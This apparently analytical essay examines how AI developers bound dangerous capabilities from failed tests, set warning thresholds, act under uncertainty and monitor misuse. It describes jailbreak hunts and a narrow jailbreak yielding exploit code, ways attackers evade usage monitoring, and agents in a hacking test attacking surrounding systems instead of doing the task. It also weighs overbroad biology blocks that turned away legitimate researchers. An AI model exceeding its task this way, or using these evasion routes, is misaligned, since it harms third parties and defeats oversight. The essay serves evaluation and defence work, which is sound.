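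Even at a 3% success rate, someone who tries 100 times, as many as in the test, has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. In general, if none of an evaluator's attempts succeeds, the upper limit on the success rate is the rate at which an attacker making the same number of attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

| Failures in a row | Upper limit on success rate | Chance of a success in 10 tries at that rate | Chance in 100 tries |
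| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 26% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |

An evaluator would need about 5,800 failed runs to bring the last column below 5%. At $10 a run, that would cost $58,000 per task. A large developer could afford this for a few tasks but not for every checkpoint. These figures are worst cases, and the true success rate may well be zero.

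The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent, but repeated attempts at a few tasks are not. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) warns about the same mistake in testing software that reads invoices, where many invoices may share one supplier's template. Suppose a model fails ten hacking tasks ten times each. If it either can or can't do a given task, the repeated attempts add almost no information. The evaluator then has ten independent failures, not 100, and the model might be able to do up to 26% of similar tasks.

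Anthropic (2026) tested whether attackers could hijack Claude Fable 5.1 while it operated a computer, with 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios. Two attempts succeeded, each in a different scenario, so the success rate was 0.07% counted by attempt but 14% counted by scenario. The second figure is more useful for judging how the model would cope with a new scenario.

However many attempts the evaluator makes, the limit applies only to the tasks, prompts, tools and budget used. A hundred failures with a poor scaffold are weak evidence about what the model could do with a good one. If an evaluator starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that the model has some ability, and the tests would find that ability nine times in ten, a negative result lowers the chance to about 4%. If the tests would find it only four times in ten, the chance falls to about 20%, and more attempts with the same method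 may not lower it further. One of the few ways to estimate how often the tests would find an ability like that is to plant one in a copy of the model.

### Building in a margin

Evaluators can rarely make thousands of attempts at a realistic task, so they build in a safety margin. One way is to test with more help than an attacker would have. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it tested snapshots from several points in training, including some without safeguards, and gave the decision-makers the scores for every snapshot. OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers, which in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) raises the model's score on one set of laboratory questions from 63% to 90%, above the experts' 80%.

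Such adjustments correct only for problems the evaluators know about. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) acknowledges that others may put much more effort into eliciting a model's abilities than the company puts into assessing them. Attackers as a group have far more time than the developer, even if any one of them has less money.

Developers can also create a margin by setting a warning level below the dangerous level. Google's "alert thresholds" are meant to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* records that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the critical level.

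The right margin depends on how fast models improve. If scores on a test rise by 4 points a month, the dangerous level is 60 and the next assessment is three months away, the warning level should be no higher than 48. But some models improve faster than the trend. Epoch AI estimated that Claude Mythos Preview was seven months ahead at exploit writing. A model that far ahead on this test would score 28 points more than expected and could pass both levels at once.

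If Google judges that a model that reached an alert threshold is still far from the critical level, it may also change the threshold. This makes sense when a test turns out to be too easy, but it also means a company eager to release a model can change the threshold after seeing the score.

Evaluators can also argue that a model lacks a dangerous capability because it fails at an easier task. If a dangerous project requires a certain step, a model that can't do that step can't complete the project alone. OpenAI reasons this way about its "Critical" level for biology, at which a model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or do all the work itself. OpenAI gave Astra four prediction tasks, such as working out how changes to a protein affect its function, and Astra missed the threshold on all four. A version without refusals also missed it on the three tasks for which OpenAI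 reports that version's score.

This argument holds only if the step is necessary and only the model can supply it. An expert might make the prediction with specialised software and use the model for something else. The thresholds are also uncertain. OpenAI found them difficult to set and relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

The easier test can also be faulty. OpenAI is retiring one in which models had to identify which of five designed proteins would bind to a target. OpenAI did not tell the models that only one would bind, but some checkpoints worked this out from a label in the test software. Astra scored 0%, far below the 30% threshold. Picking one protein at random would be right about 20% of the time, so the score may reflect how Astra answered more than what it knew about proteins.

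### Decisions made in doubt

In May 2025, Anthropic had to decide how to release Opus 4 without knowing whether it could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon. In one trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to plan how to acquire such a weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%, or 2.53 times as high. Anthropic had decided beforehand that a ratio of up to 2.8 was acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk.

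The result was under the limit, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out the danger. The uncertainty supports that judgement, because each average had a margin of 13 points either way, and moving them to opposite ends of their ranges gives ratios from about 1.3 to 6.3. Anthropic released the model under its AI Safety Level 3 standard, which requires stronger safeguards against misuse and theft, and called this a "precautionary, provisional action". Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI and Google DeepMind also strengthened their protections in 2025 because they could not rule out help with biological weapons.

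OpenAI still makes its biology decisions this way. Astra passed the warning level for "High" risk (substantial help to novices) on three of four tests, but it passed one of those only after OpenAI counted refusals as correct. The company thinks two of the three tests may no longer distinguish between models. It treats Astra as High as a precaution and says further laboratory trials could change the conclusion.

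In computer security, a similar doubt led OpenAI to restrict its own work with its model Astra before release. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model during training and testing. Precautions that began only at release would have come too late for the risks during this earlier work.

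Anthropic now uses two levels for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers significant help with known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with new ones. In September 2026 the company said it was hard to be fully confident that any model had reached CB-1, but it treated Claude Mythos 5.1 as if it had. Anthropic called this kind of precaution provisional in May 2025, when it was similarly unsure about a model, but it has since become standard practice.

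Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 to be below CB-2 because experts who worked with it found its new ideas weak and its strategic judgement poor. For the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, Anthropic ran only automated tests and argued that a model less capable than several others below CB-2 must be below it too. This inference is usually reasonable, but it could fail for a capability the model gained while being trained for something else. Haiku 5.5 did better than Mythos 5.1 on the part of one test that involved predicting the properties of RNA sequences. Anthropic also found that Haiku 5.5 struggled to use those predictions to design new sequences, which is better evidence that it is below CB-2 than its general rank.

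### What caution costs

These precautions burden people doing legitimate work. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent most questions about biology and chemistry to an older model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the company was no longer sure its narrow block on weapons questions was enough, partly because the underlying model could predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. This ability is useful for gene therapy but could also help someone design dangerous viruses. The model beat specialised protein models at this task, though Anthropic had not explicitly trained it to do so.

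Anthropic said the safeguards affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Some people could be affected much more often than that. For example, the safeguards might redirect most of a biologist's questions and none of a lawyer's.

The company replies that the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months while it built more precise filters. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues similarly in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that someone sent to the older model 5% of the time would otherwise have had to use it all the time.

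This is a good answer to most users, who gained a better model for their other work, but it helps biologists less because the block removed much of the benefit for them. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a new filter cut biology-related redirections by about 85% in August, with the largest improvement for ordinary health questions. The company conceded that Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research, and it offers vetted life scientists access to models with looser safeguards. A broad block is therefore easier to defend if it is temporary and comes with a plan for narrowing it.

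### Results with an expiry date

A negative result can go out of date even if nobody changes the model. Suppose each attempt at an attack costs $10 and has a 0.5% chance of success. An attacker with $1,000 can make 100 attempts and has a 39% chance of at least one success. If the price falls to $2.50, the same money buys 400 attempts and the chance rises to 87%.

Scaffolds also spread. In November 2025, Anthropic described how a suspected state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out largely autonomous attacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that by September 2026 anyone could download software that reproduced much of that group's scaffold. An earlier assessment that assumed ordinary criminals could not build such a scaffold would now need to be repeated. New training data can also make an assessment out of date. Yang and colleagues, for example, used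 new data to roughly double Qwen 3.5's score at reproducing software flaws.

Re-testing changed OpenAI's conclusion about Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that the model had reached the Critical level, three and a half weeks after OpenAI said it could not rule that out. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried that it might have seen the answers in training. The company built a new version of the test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, and it used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In separate tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of an operating system. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards.

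Google plans a new full assessment when a later version of a model is materially more capable, but a better scaffold or a cheaper chip can increase the danger from an existing version. Google also allows for more frequent testing if progress is faster than expected, which depends on someone noticing the faster progress.

Some assessments are also hard to repeat. A company can rerun an automated test overnight when a new tool appears, but it can't reconvene its experts every time. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside review of the decision on Mythos 5.1, points out how much that decision depended on tests run with people. To the reviewers' knowledge, Anthropic had last added an automated test for CB-2 in May 2026.

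It would help evaluators to record a negative result with its conditions, for example "no successes in 100 attempts at 20 tasks, with this scaffold and $10 a run, in December 2026". They can then name the events that should prompt a re-test, such as a large fall in price or a public scaffold that does much better on similar tasks.

### What monitoring has caught

A company that runs a model on its own computers can monitor how people use it. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic caught suspected state-sponsored spies, criminals and makers of commercial spyware, among others, this way. One espionage group, which Anthropic linked to Russia, targeted more than 20 organisations. It had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware and rebuild any that was detected. In another case, AI agents did nearly all the work of stealing login data for more than 40 companies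 in about 34 hours. WDBO, a news station, reported that some users had also attempted research that could have led to biological weapons.

These cases show what attackers can do against real defenders, which most simulated networks don't test. But Anthropic chose them because they were notable, so they don't show how common such misuse is. Apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, none involved Fable or Mythos models. That may be because the safeguards worked or because the monitoring missed something. The worth of this negative result depends on how much misuse the monitoring would have detected.

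Monitoring can also fail without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes eleven months in which a setting meant for internal use switched off both the filters and the record of what they flagged. Anthropic later had a model search the conversations, and it marked 1,197 as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen safeguard tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

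That is reassuring about the 62, provided the model flagged the right conversations. The sample of 30 is weaker evidence, because if staff drew it from the 378 flagged tests and found nothing, up to about 35 of the 378 could still have been misuse. Anthropic acknowledged that, before April 2026, an attacker could probably have got a job testing safeguards at one of its contractors. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had not noticed this gap earlier.

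Outside researchers can find what a company's own search missed. Before Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, participants in a programme that pays bounties for discoveries spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that makes a model behave as if it had no safeguards. They found none. Within days of the release, Amazon researchers had found a narrower technique that got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code demonstrating an attack.

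The US government responded on 12 June with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check nationalities quickly, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that much weaker models could write the same demonstration, so the technique had not released any ability unique to Fable 5. A new filter blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless programming requests. The bounty result was accurate for universal jailbreaks, but the 1,000 hours spent looking for one had provided little evidence about narrow jailbreaks.

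Accidents can also reveal what tests missed. While OpenAI ran the ExploitGym hacking test, its AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then used the hardest tasks from that test to see whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of runs and Astra in none. This is a change in propensity. OpenAI later cautioned that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

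Even good monitoring can miss misuse. In one of the criminal cases, attackers used a customer's stolen access key for about three weeks, so their requests came from a legitimate account. Someone can also split a project between several companies' models, or make each request look like ordinary research. Anthropic now keeps records of all use of its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests, but a patient attacker could spread them over a longer period.

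A developer that releases a model's weights gives up nearly all of its ability to monitor and restrict how the model is used. People can run the model on their own machines, where the developer sees neither their questions nor the answers. Researchers can still study the altered versions that people share, but not the ones they keep private. Bengio and colleagues cite analyses that found many of the shared versions were built for harmful tasks or stripped of safeguards. Anthropic could suspend Fable 5 within days of its release and add a filter before restoring access, but no developer can do that to copies people have already downloaded.
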